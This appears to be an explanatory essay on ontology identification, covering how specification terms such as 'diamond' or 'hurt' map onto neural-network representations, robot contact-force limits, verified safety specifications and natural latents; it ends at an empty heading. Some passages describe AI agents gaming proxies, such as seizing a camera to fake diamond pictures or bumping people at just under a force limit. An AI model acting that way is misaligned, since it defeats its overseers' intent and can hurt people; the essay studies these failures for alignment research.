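# Tying the terms of an AI specification to what a neural network represents

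## Specifications, concepts and internal representations

A specification is a statement of what a system should or should not do. It can be a formula, a test or a page of prose, and it always uses terms, such as "harm" in a rule for a chatbot or "energy" in a rule for a power plant controller. These terms come from the writer's ontology, which is the set of things and properties that a person, theory or model uses to describe the world. A chemist's ontology includes atoms and bonds, while an accountant's includes assets and debts. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, also form some description of the world, but with internal quantities that no engineer picked or labelled. One name for the problem of matching a specification's terms to these quantities is ontology identification, and its standard example is a machine that makes diamonds.

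### From input to activations

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that define this arithmetic, and they stay fixed after training. The intermediate results change with each input, and an activation is the list of these numbers at one layer for one input or position.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting list of numbers for each, often several thousand numbers long, and then adds to that list layer by layer. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ comes from the previous one in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

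$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part, Attn, moves information between positions in the text, so the list at the word "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

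Training sets the weights. A program takes $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ in small steps to lower the average error of the network's outputs $f_\theta(x_i)$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{error}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The activations do not appear in this formula, so they matter only through the outputs they lead to. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

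A transformer's outputs do not determine the numbers in its activations. Suppose we apply a rotation $R$ to the space a trained transformer's activations live in. Every component that added a vector $v$ to the running list of activations now adds $Rv$, and every component that read the list through a matrix $W$ now reads it through $WR^\top$. Because $R^\top R$ is the identity, each reading still gives $WR^\top R v = Wv$. The outputs and the error stay the same, but almost every number in the activations can change. An engineer therefore cannot look up in advance what, say, the 412th number in the list means.

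Networks with the same behaviour can differ by more than a rotation, which only relabels the representation. One may rely on properties that hold up in new settings while another relies on shortcuts, and Barez and colleagues point out that testing outputs cannot tell them apart until the shortcut fails. Behaviour still constrains what a network represents. A network that predicts chemistry textbooks well must carry information that separates diamond from graphite, because the next words depend on it. Training does not settle what form that information takes or, more problematically, exactly where its boundaries lie.

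### When an activation represents something

An activation can carry information about diamond without the network using that information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" and sorts the uses into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it depends on statistically, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second, the information must also serve the system's goals or be in a format that the rest of the system could read. Fine detail about wall texture doesn't help a rat looking for food in a maze, but it does help if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in such a tangled form that the brain has to process them much further before it can act on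 that information. At the third level, the system uses the state, so the state has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

The first level, carrying information, is not enough for representation. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022), a short opinion paper, uses the classic example of smoke, which indicates fire but does not represent it in any meaningful sense because smoke cannot be wrong in the way a representation can. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for a cup on the right. The person's visual system holds exactly as much information about the cup as it did without the glasses, so an account based on information alone cannot show that anything went wrong.

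*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns these ideas into three tests for networks, adapted from the philosopher Harding. Here $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, and $Z$ is a property, such as "this passage is about diamond".

- Information: the mutual information $I(h(x); Z)$, a measure of how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is high enough that a small classifier can predict $Z$ from $h(x)$.
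- Use: removing that information from the activation makes the network worse at tasks that depend on $Z$.
- Misrepresentation: copying the information from an input that has $Z$ into the processing of an input that lacks it makes the network more likely, in a predictable way, to treat the second input as having $Z$.

Under the third test, copying the pattern for diamond into the network's activations for a sentence about coal should push the network towards describing coal as hard and transparent. The first test needs only recorded activations and labels, while the other two require intervening in the running network. Many published claims about what networks represent rest on the first test alone. It is therefore safest to define an internal representation weakly, as a pattern in the activations that carries information about something. Whether the network uses the pattern is a separate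 question that needs its own experiments.

A network seldom represents a concept with a single number. Individual units often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list of activations. They use methods such as linear probes (weighted sums fitted to labelled examples) and sparse autoencoders (second networks that break activations into a few entries from a large dictionary).

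The goal of such a search is to find a concept, which is a reusable way of grouping cases, whether or not humans have a word for it. Barez and colleagues illustrate reusability with "bank". Context determines whether the word means the lender or the riverside, but the concept "financial institution" is the same in every sentence where it means the lender. A network's groupings may not match dictionary definitions. When somebody proposes an internal representation as the model's version of a term in the specification, that representation is called the term's counterpart, and the match is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

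### The diamond maximiser

"Diamond" can mean a word in a specification, a material in the world or, perhaps, a variable in a network. People switch between these meanings without noticing, because for people the three mostly correspond.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) first described what happens when the terms of an agent's goal do not match the terms in which the agent represents the world. De Blanc observed that the goal is often a utility function $U$, which gives a score to each state in some ontology $O_0$. If the agent describes the world in a different ontology $O_1$, $U$ cannot score the agent's states until somebody supplies a translation $\phi$ from states of $O_1$ to states of $O_0$. The agent can then compute $U(\phi(s))$ for a state $s$ of its own. In de Blanc's example, an agent is told to hold a region at a certain temperature. The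 programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent's quantum physics may not refer to atoms at all.

Three years later Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed this as a technical problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research agenda. The problem is how to take goals stated in one ontology and find that ontology inside a model of the world, and which kinds of model make this possible. They used diamond as their example goal because it can be defined in one line, whereas a failure to specify human values could be due to the complexity of those values. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, measures the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. An earlier wording apparently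 said three instead of four until a reader queried it. Carbon atoms in graphite are bonded to three others, so an agent built to that draft would have maximized graphite instead of diamond.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives names to two things that can go wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

The first problem is an unknown substrate, where the programmers do not know what the term refers to in the world. Suppose they want an agent to maximise diamond, but they know atomic physics and no nuclear physics. They build an agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Its models represent a carbon atom as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with, which makes diamond easy to count. The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments, which no simple universe of classical atoms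 could produce. On Arbital's analysis, the simplest such universe that could produce them contains a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer, with unpredictable effects on the real one.

Letting the agent believe in quantum physics does not help if the scoring rule still looks for atoms. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes this version, and it comes down to one line of probability. Suppose the agent gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to universes in which its rule finds no carbon and scores zero, and a tiny $\varepsilon$ to universes with fundamental carbon atoms. The expected score of an action $a$ is

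$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 + \varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, \text{fundamental carbon}]$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action ranks highest. However small $\varepsilon$ gets, the agent's entire behaviour depends on worlds it is almost certain it does not live in.

To a person, the obvious repair seems to be to identify carbon atoms as nuclei with six protons. Arbital notes that a repair like this also settles cases nobody had thought about. For example, carbon-14, which is chemically like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon under Yudkowsky's definition, while the older use of the word had left the question open. This hardly matters for diamond, but it matters more for "person", where a definition rewritten in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities would also determine whether chimpanzees count.

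The second failure is an unknown representation. Here the programmers know what diamond is, and the agent may have an excellent model of it, but nobody knows which part of the model represents it. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensations. The programmers can read each hypothesis's predictions, because those are predictions about a camera feed, but the machinery that produces the predictions might hold an atom-by-atom map of the world in a format that no one can read. If the programmers instead reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, it does best by taking over the camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later developed this problem into an example about a guarded diamond.

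The second failure is the pressing one for present-day networks. Language models answer questions about carbon bonding, so they must represent that information somewhere, but they come with no record of where. If someone makes such a record, it can become outdated even without new physics. According to Arbital, the most efficient way to represent diamond will probably change well before anyone makes a discovery about what diamonds are.

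### Learning the term from examples

A commenter on the Arbital page thought the whole problem was "an artifact of the toy example", because nobody sensible would write a definition of diamond directly into an agent's model of the world. The commenter argued that an agent would learn what words refer to from its perceptions, and that the process that taught it the meaning of "programmer" could also carry that meaning over to a new physics. The commenter granted that some real difficulty remains in getting agents to pursue things in the outside world, but found this a strange way to describe it.

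The objection is right about hand-written goals, and practice has moved in the direction the commenter favored, since current models learn their terms from enormous amounts of text. But learning does not settle which concept the examples have taught. Soares retells an old parable about a classifier that had to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographers took all the pictures without tanks on a sunny day and all the pictures with tanks on a cloudy one.

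| Picture | In the training data? | Concept A: "there is a tank" | Concept B: "the sky is cloudy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty woods, sunny day | Yes | No | No |
| Tank in woods, cloudy day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty woods, cloudy day | No | No | **Yes** |
| Tank in woods, sunny day | No | **Yes** | No |

On the first two rows A and B give identical answers, so a network that computes A has the same error $L(\theta)$ as one that computes B, and the error gives no reason to prefer either. In the parable the classifier learned brightness, yet it did extremely well on pictures held back for testing because they came from the same two days as the training pictures. A held-out test can show that a network has memorised its examples, but not that it has learned the wrong concept if the test set has the same gap as the training set.

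The tank story is a parable that illustrates a logical problem, not evidence of how often the problem occurs. The same logic applies directly to the terms people care about. Soares imagines training data in which happy people get high ratings and suffering people get low ones. "Happy human" and "human-shaped thing that proclaims happiness" both fit all of this data, but only the second includes an animatronic doll that says it is happy. Programmers could easily leave dolls out of the data because the answer seems too obvious to state. One remedy is a system that identifies what its examples leave open and asks about it. Soares worries about the order of the questions, since the system might spend a week on wind patterns and another on elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

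Another way to tell A from B is to look inside the network. Roughly in order, researchers write the specification in terms that could match something in a model, judge whether this model's training is likely to have given it the same concept, and search for a counterpart in the activations. They then check that the counterpart and the term cover the same cases, especially unusual ones, and run an experiment to find out whether the network uses the counterpart or merely contains it. If the term comes from physics, the checks can be stricter, because physical laws determine which values to expect. Researchers can also train the model to report what it represents, or translate activations directly into words, but both methods eventually run into concepts that have no human word. Because developers keep retraining their models, someone has to check later whether the match still holds.

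## Writing a specification whose terms can be tied to a model

A robot arm must not hurt a person who works next to it. An engineer can write this requirement as a formula over physical quantities, as a rule over concepts that a program reads from a network's activations, or as prose. The choice affects who decides what "hurt" means. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of ways for people and AI systems to exchange information, from a network's internal representations through natural language to formal symbols with unambiguous meanings. The paper notes that somebody often has to specify the formal symbols by hand. Robot engineers have already done much of this work for "hurt".

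### A limit in newtons

Most industrial robots work behind fences, but collaborative robots work within reach of people, and safety standards allow them some contact if it is gentle enough. The current standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, dates from February 2025. It absorbs an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, and IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, confirms that the new standard contains limit values for contact. Slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF show that ISO/TS 15066 divides the body into 29 parts and sets the contact limit for each at the onset of pain. The limit for a finger is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, according to the gripper manufacturer Robotiq.

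The limit depends on whether the robot traps a body part or only bumps into it. *Cobot Safety*, an online guide for people who install these robots, also gives 140 N for the chest, but only for clamping. The limit for a brief bump is about twice as high. According to the guide, half the installations its writers see wrongly use 140 N as the limit for every contact. An engineer who copies the number into a formula without the word "clamped" changes the requirement.

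A force limit alone also allows some injuries. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable when it handles a knife. Suppose the blade presses on a hand with a force of 10 N along 10 mm of an edge 0.1 mm wide. The force is a fourteenth of the 140 N limit for a finger, but it acts on one square millimetre, so the pressure is 10 N/mm² and the blade cuts the hand. A padded plate of 20 cm² pressing with the full 140 N produces only 0.07 N/mm².

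The standards therefore limit pressure as well. Under DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, a robot fails if it exceeds either limit. That rules out the knife, but a padded arm that slowly pushes someone backwards off a step could still pass. Instead of setting a numerical limit for such cases, DGUV says that the robot must not knock the operator over. It also prohibits any contact with the eyes or larynx, however light.

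Other contacts exceed the limit without hurting anyone. Nelson Shea describes the pain thresholds as conservative, so a padded plate that clamps a worker's chest at 145 N is over the limit but would probably not leave a bruise. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* counts swelling or a minor bruise as the onset of injury. This error does little harm, since it leads only to an unnecessary redesign or a slower robot.

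With both limits, the requirement becomes

$$\Pr\big(F_b(t) > F_b^{\max}\ \text{or}\ p_b(t) > p_b^{\max}\ \text{for some } b \text{ and some } t \le T\big) \le \delta$$

where $F_b(t)$ and $p_b(t)$ are the force and pressure on body region $b$ at time $t$, and $F_b^{\max}$ and $p_b^{\max}$ are the limits for that region and type of contact. The chance that the arm exceeds any limit before time $T$ must be at most $\delta$.

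### Guaranteed safe AI

To check such a formula before the arm touches anyone, an engineer needs to predict the forces on a body from the controller's commands. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general scheme with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what its builders are uncertain about. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of the world model's variables. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

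The world model for the arm would include the masses and speeds of the arm's parts, the shape of the tool and the person's behaviour. People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check every one. The set might contain every hand movement up to some maximum speed.

The guarantee holds only as far as the world model is right. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ time steps, and the verifier has proved that the controller meets the specification in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the controller then meets it in the real world with probability at least

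$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A controller that acts 1,000 times a second takes 28.8 million steps in an eight-hour shift. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 97% for one shift, but less than 0.1% for a working year of 250 shifts. The arm may still be safe all year, but the proof gives little reason to expect it.

This form assumes nothing about the concepts inside the network that drives the arm, because the formula refers to variables in the world model. Whoever builds the world model supplies the ontology. Engineers have done this by hand for aircraft controllers. For messier settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program for human experts to audit. Developers could also train a black-box simulator, but then nobody would have chosen its variables, and the problem of ontology identification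 would recur in the world model.

Writing "harm" in these variables at all is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree. A measurable proxy may match people's judgements in ordinary use but stop matching them once a system optimises against it. Training that rewards a robot arm for speed and penalises it only for forces above 140 N will favour bumping into people at 139 N over slowing down. Dalrymple and colleagues still specify their example household robot in words, saying that no harm should come to humans. The industrial limits would not replace those words, because DGUV's guidance does not cover household robots and ISO (2025) appears to exclude places where the public has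 access.

The main attempt to build the scheme has moved away from such cases for now. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its aim was to show that advanced AI can work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, with the further hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. By May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new statement of the programme's aims, its director, Ammann,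 also reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists as the track open for new proposals. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers invented its terms and can define them exactly. For example, they can specify "no login without the correct password" without referring to anything subjective, such as a person's pain threshold.

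For other fields, Ammann describes a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which experts and AI agents can express and combine many kinds of model. It would provide rules for writing ontologies, but somebody would still have to define the terms for each application. Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the proving, so people must audit the specifications and their assumptions most carefully.

### The pointers problem

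The easiest way to avoid building a world model is to write the requirement in terms of sensor readings, for instance as a limit on the torque measured in the arm's joints. However, *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains that people mainly value things in their own models of the world rather than sensor readings. For example, they value a colleague being unhurt, which they infer from what they see and hear. Such things are latent variables, which a model infers to explain its data rather than observing directly.

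Write $X$ for the latent variables in a person's model and $U(X)$ for how much the person values them. Given observations $o$, the person judges an action $a$ by the expected value $\mathbb{E}[U(X) \mid o, a]$, computed in their own model. A specification over sensor readings is instead some function $g$ of the readings $r(s)$ that a state of the world $s$ produces. If two states produce the same readings, then

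$$r(s_1) = r(s_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(r(s_1)) = g(r(s_2))$$

for every possible $g$. If a colleague is hurt in one of those states and fine in the other, no specification over those readings can separate them, however carefully someone writes it.

The arm has this problem. DGUV notes that monitoring the torque also controls the pressure on a person's skin, but only if the engineer accounts for the shape of the robot's edges. If a technician replaces a rounded gripper with a sharp one of the same weight, the same torque readings can correspond to a much higher pressure. The change can't be detected from the readings, so the engineer has to include the gripper's shape in the model.

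More sensors would help with this, as would a better world model. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow specifications over unobserved variables, and even over how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. But Wentworth's problem also requires finding the variable in the machine's model that corresponds to the one in the person's. De Blanc's translation between ontologies had the same purpose, but de Blanc's programmers had their own ontology written down, whereas here it is inside people's heads. There may also be no matching variable. For example, somebody might want to please the ghosts of their ancestors, but a good world model would have no variable for ghosts.

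Pain is unusually easy to tie to a measurement because people can report it. One of DGUV's projects, with the University of Mainz, set out to map human pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against the body, which ties a variable in people's models to one that an instrument can measure. Even this connection depends on conditions. DGUV (2019) hypothesized that the smaller the contact area, the less force it takes to cause pain, which would mean that there is no single force at which pain begins. No comparable instrument exists for "harm" in the broad sense or for "honest".

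### Rules over named concepts

Another approach is to let a trained network supply the difficult terms and to use logic only to combine them. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, built a small language of this kind, Con_spec, for networks that classify images. Its whole grammar is

$$E ::= {>}(x, con_1, con_2)\ \mid\ \mathrm{predict}(x, c)\ \mid\ \neg E\ \mid\ E \wedge E\ \mid\ E \vee E$$

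The first expression is true if concept $con_1$ is stronger than concept $con_2$ in image $x$, and the second if the network assigns $x$ to class $c$. The others are "not", "and" and "or", which can also be combined to express "if ... then". For example, $\mathrm{predict}(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$ requires the concept "wheels" to be stronger than "ears" in every image the network classifies as a truck.

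The logic is ordinary, so everything depends on how the program measures the strength of a concept. Mangal and colleagues borrowed the meanings from CLIP, a second model that had learned to match images with captions. They fitted a matrix $M$ and a vector $d$ to convert the classifier's activations $f_{enc}(x)$ into CLIP's space, and defined

$$\mathrm{strength}(con, x) = \cos\big(M f_{enc}(x) + d,\ q_{con}\big)$$

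Here $q_{con}$ is the average of CLIP's vectors for several captions about the concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Nobody had to label images by hand to define a concept.

One rule they checked was $\mathrm{predict}(truck) \Rightarrow rectangular > patterned$. The classifier, a standard image network called ResNet18, was right on 96.7% of test images across ten classes. They drew a box around the activations that truck images produce. A solver searched the box for a counterexample, a list of activations that the network's last layer would classify as a truck but in which "patterned" was stronger than "rectangular". Each search took seconds because the last layer is linear. This rule had the smallest violation of the truck rules, but they did not prove it for the whole box. The rule $wheels > \textit{colored-eyes}$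 did much worse.

The rules generally held only in small regions, and a few of the boxes in which every rule held contained only one image. The counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because most points in a box are not the activations of any real photograph. Mangal and colleagues suspect that many of the violations come from such points.

A proof in this language is sound only relative to the meanings borrowed from CLIP. In one case, the classifier classified a plane as a ship. CLIP identified the plane correctly from the photograph, but classified it as a ship when given the classifier's converted activations. Mangal and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two models' representation spaces do not match perfectly. An auditor might also want this result, since the purpose is to find out what the classifier represents, including its mistakes.

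*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models and takes the terms from the model's own features. Each concept has a name, a function that scores it from the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and a threshold above which it counts as true. A program applies the user's rules to the true concepts until nothing new follows. From "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" it can conclude "Golden Gate Bridge", even if no feature represents that bridge. The program can also steer the model by adding vectors for the conclusions to the model's activations.

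Helff and colleagues tested rules such as $Terrorism \rightarrow Unsafe$ on about 3,000 texts from BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harmful content. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unsafe and safe texts, for which guessing gives 50%. Plain autoencoder features reached 57.9%, and the best version of ActivationReasoning reached 83.0%. Since these rules only connect each category to "Unsafe", most of the improvement must come from better thresholds and combinations of features rather than from the logic. For misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, the best version reached only 62.0%. Helff and colleagues attribute such weak results to the lack of a feature that matches the category, which rules cannot fix.

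For the robot arm, suppose a camera network chooses between "continue" and "stop". In Con_spec, the requirement could be

$$\mathrm{predict}(continue) \Rightarrow \textit{empty workspace} > \textit{human hand}$$

and in the style of ActivationReasoning one could add $SharpTool \wedge PersonNear \rightarrow Unsafe$, which covers the knife without anyone having to calculate a pressure. A person can read these rules and change them without retraining the network. But Con_spec judges one image at a time and contains no forces, so it cannot express "stop within a tenth of a second" or "press more gently". This form also assumes more about the model than the formula does. The network must have a usable counterpart for every name in the rule, and if its "human hand" leaves out hands in gloves, the rule can be proved and the arm can still crush a glove with a hand in it. Learned concepts can fail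 in this way even when the logic is perfect.

### Prose

The third way is to write the requirement in ordinary language and train the model to follow it. For the arm it might read:

> Do not hurt anyone near you. A light bump is acceptable, but do not cut, trap, burn or knock anyone over, and do not frighten people by moving fast near their faces. People should be able to work beside you without having to watch you. If you are not sure that a movement is safe, stop and ask.

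This covers the knife and the step without any measurements, and would probably cover hot soup, which none of the contact limits mention. The wording leaves open whether the harmless clamp at 145 N counts as trapping someone, and so whether it is allowed. The third sentence gives a reason, and a model that understands the reason can apply it to cases the writer didn't list.

Developers now largely specify the behaviour of their main language models this way. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation. OpenAI says in *An updated Model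 Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

The argument for prose follows from the pointers problem. If people's values refer to variables in their own heads, a word like "hurt" is the usual way of pointing to one. Language models have learned from an enormous number of examples of people using the word, and no formula covers nearly as many cases. But prose also assumes the most about the model, which must have learned roughly the concept the writer meant and must act on it. If the arm's "hurt" only includes injuries that people complain about, the paragraph above permits harm to anyone who keeps quiet, and nothing in the text would show it. Nobody can calculate whether a given movement complies either, so disputes about the meaning have to be settled by a person's judgement or the model's.

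Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Prose that a black-box AI interprets is at level 2, hand-written formulas for limited properties are at level 3, and logic over learned concepts is at level 4. Level 7 would be a complete formal account of everything people want. The ranking leaves out how likely each form is to succeed. For example, a force limit works today, while the concept rules of Mangal and colleagues held only in small regions.

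An engineer can combine these approaches. The force and pressure limits can run in the arm's basic controls, where speed is essential. Contact signals contain frequencies of up to 100 Hz, so a force can peak within a few milliseconds. Concept rules can stop the arm when a camera network detects a hand near a blade, and prose can guide a slower model that plans the task. Under DGUV's measurement rules, however, engineers measuring contact forces may not count any limit on force or speed that is not an official safety function. They must either switch it off or assume the worst case, so gentleness the arm had learned from prose would not help it pass the test.

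## Deciding whether a model is likely to share a concept

A rule such as "stop if a hand is near the blade" needs a network with some counterpart for "hand". Looking for one takes labelled examples and a lot of experimental work. A failed search is hard to interpret, because the counterpart may not exist or the method may have missed it, so it would help to know beforehand whether the network is likely to have one. A theorem from 2025 gives conditions that an engineer can check for a particular term, and there is a large, contested literature on measuring how similar trained networks are.

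### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data using different latent variables. It asks when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. In the case of an AI specification, Alice is the person who writes it and Bob is the model.

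Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the data, such as the pictures from two cameras. The answer depends on two conditions that a latent $\Lambda$ may or may not meet:

- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Once you know $\Lambda$, one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines the latent, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

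A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer in any small region gives the same temperature, and once you know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give you almost no further information about those in a distant one.

The theorem is that if Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ mediates between the parts and Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ is redundant across them, then $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$. If it were not, then for some fixed value of $\Lambda_B$, Alice's latent could still be either "hot" or "cold". $X_1$ and $X_2$ would each sometimes indicate hot and sometimes cold, and redundancy requires them to agree every time. But the parts are independent once $\Lambda_B$ is fixed, so $X_1$ would sometimes indicate hot while $X_2$ indicated cold,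 which is a contradiction.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse that, when Alice's latent mediates too, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is redundant. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates, and Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ alone determines it. The same argument applies to $X_2$, so each variable alone must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in their labels.

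A term in a specification only has to be redundant, while the model's latent has to mediate. "Diamond" is redundant because either half of a gemstone is enough to show that the stone is diamond. It doesn't mediate because it doesn't explain everything the halves have in common, such as their colour and the orientation of their crystal lattice.

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version, with errors measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip). Let $\varepsilon_{med}$ be the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once $\Lambda_B$ is fixed, and $\varepsilon_{red}$ the most uncertainty that either part leaves about $\Lambda_A$. The uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's is then at most

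$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

The bound takes two steps of standard information theory:

$$\begin{aligned} H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) &= H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B, X_1) + I(\Lambda_A; X_1 \mid \Lambda_B) \\ &\le H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2) \end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the uncertainty into the part that remains after learning $X_1$ and the part that learning $X_1$ removes. The removed part is either information that $X_1$ shares with $X_2$, which is at most $\varepsilon_{med}$, or uncertainty that would remain after learning $X_2$, which is at most $\varepsilon_{red}$.

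### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and both are equally likely at the start. Alice's latent is the bias, so she begins with one bit of uncertainty. We split the flips into a first and a second half. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly, and the only question is how well each half determines it. If a half has $m$ flips and $k$ of them are heads, the odds in favour of 0.8 are

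$$\frac{0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{\,m-k}}{0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{\,m-k}} = 4^{\,2k-m}$$

With ten flips in total, each half has five. Three heads and two tails give odds of 4 to 1, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Four heads give 64 to 1 and leave 0.115 bits, and five heads give 1,024 to 1 and leave 0.011 bits. Counting the mirror-image results with more tails, these three cases occur 25.6%, 41.6% and 32.8% of the time, so on average a half leaves

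$$0.256 \times 0.722 + 0.416 \times 0.115 + 0.328 \times 0.011 \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

With 100 flips each half has 50, and a close result almost never happens.

| Flips in total | Flips per half | Chance that the best guess from one half is wrong | Uncertainty that one half leaves | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 10 | 5 | 5.8% | 0.24 bits | 0.47 bits |
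| 100 | 50 | 0.00013% | 0.000005 bits | 0.00001 bits |

Suppose Bob has never thought about bias, and his latent is the number of heads in the first half. This count also mediates between the two halves, because the order of the first-half flips has no bearing on the second half. With 100 flips, Alice can infer the bias from Bob's count, since more than 25 heads almost certainly means 0.8. With ten flips, a count of three makes her only 80% sure that the bias is 0.8. With two flips, the bound on her remaining uncertainty exceeds the one bit she started with, so it guarantees nothing.

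The table also shows that how the data is divided into parts matters. A single flip always leaves 0.72 bits, so 100 flips treated as 100 separate parts would fail the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the data. For example, they treat 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two blocks of 500.

More data helps so much here because the two possible biases are far apart. In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, the bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and the latent is which side came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Another 1,000 flips leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the latent, over ten thousand times as much as 50 flips leave in the table. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to 0.5. A vague term such as "harm" probably behaves the same way, so the guarantee can be strong for typical cases and still weak near the boundary, where people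 argue about the specification.

### When the guarantee fails

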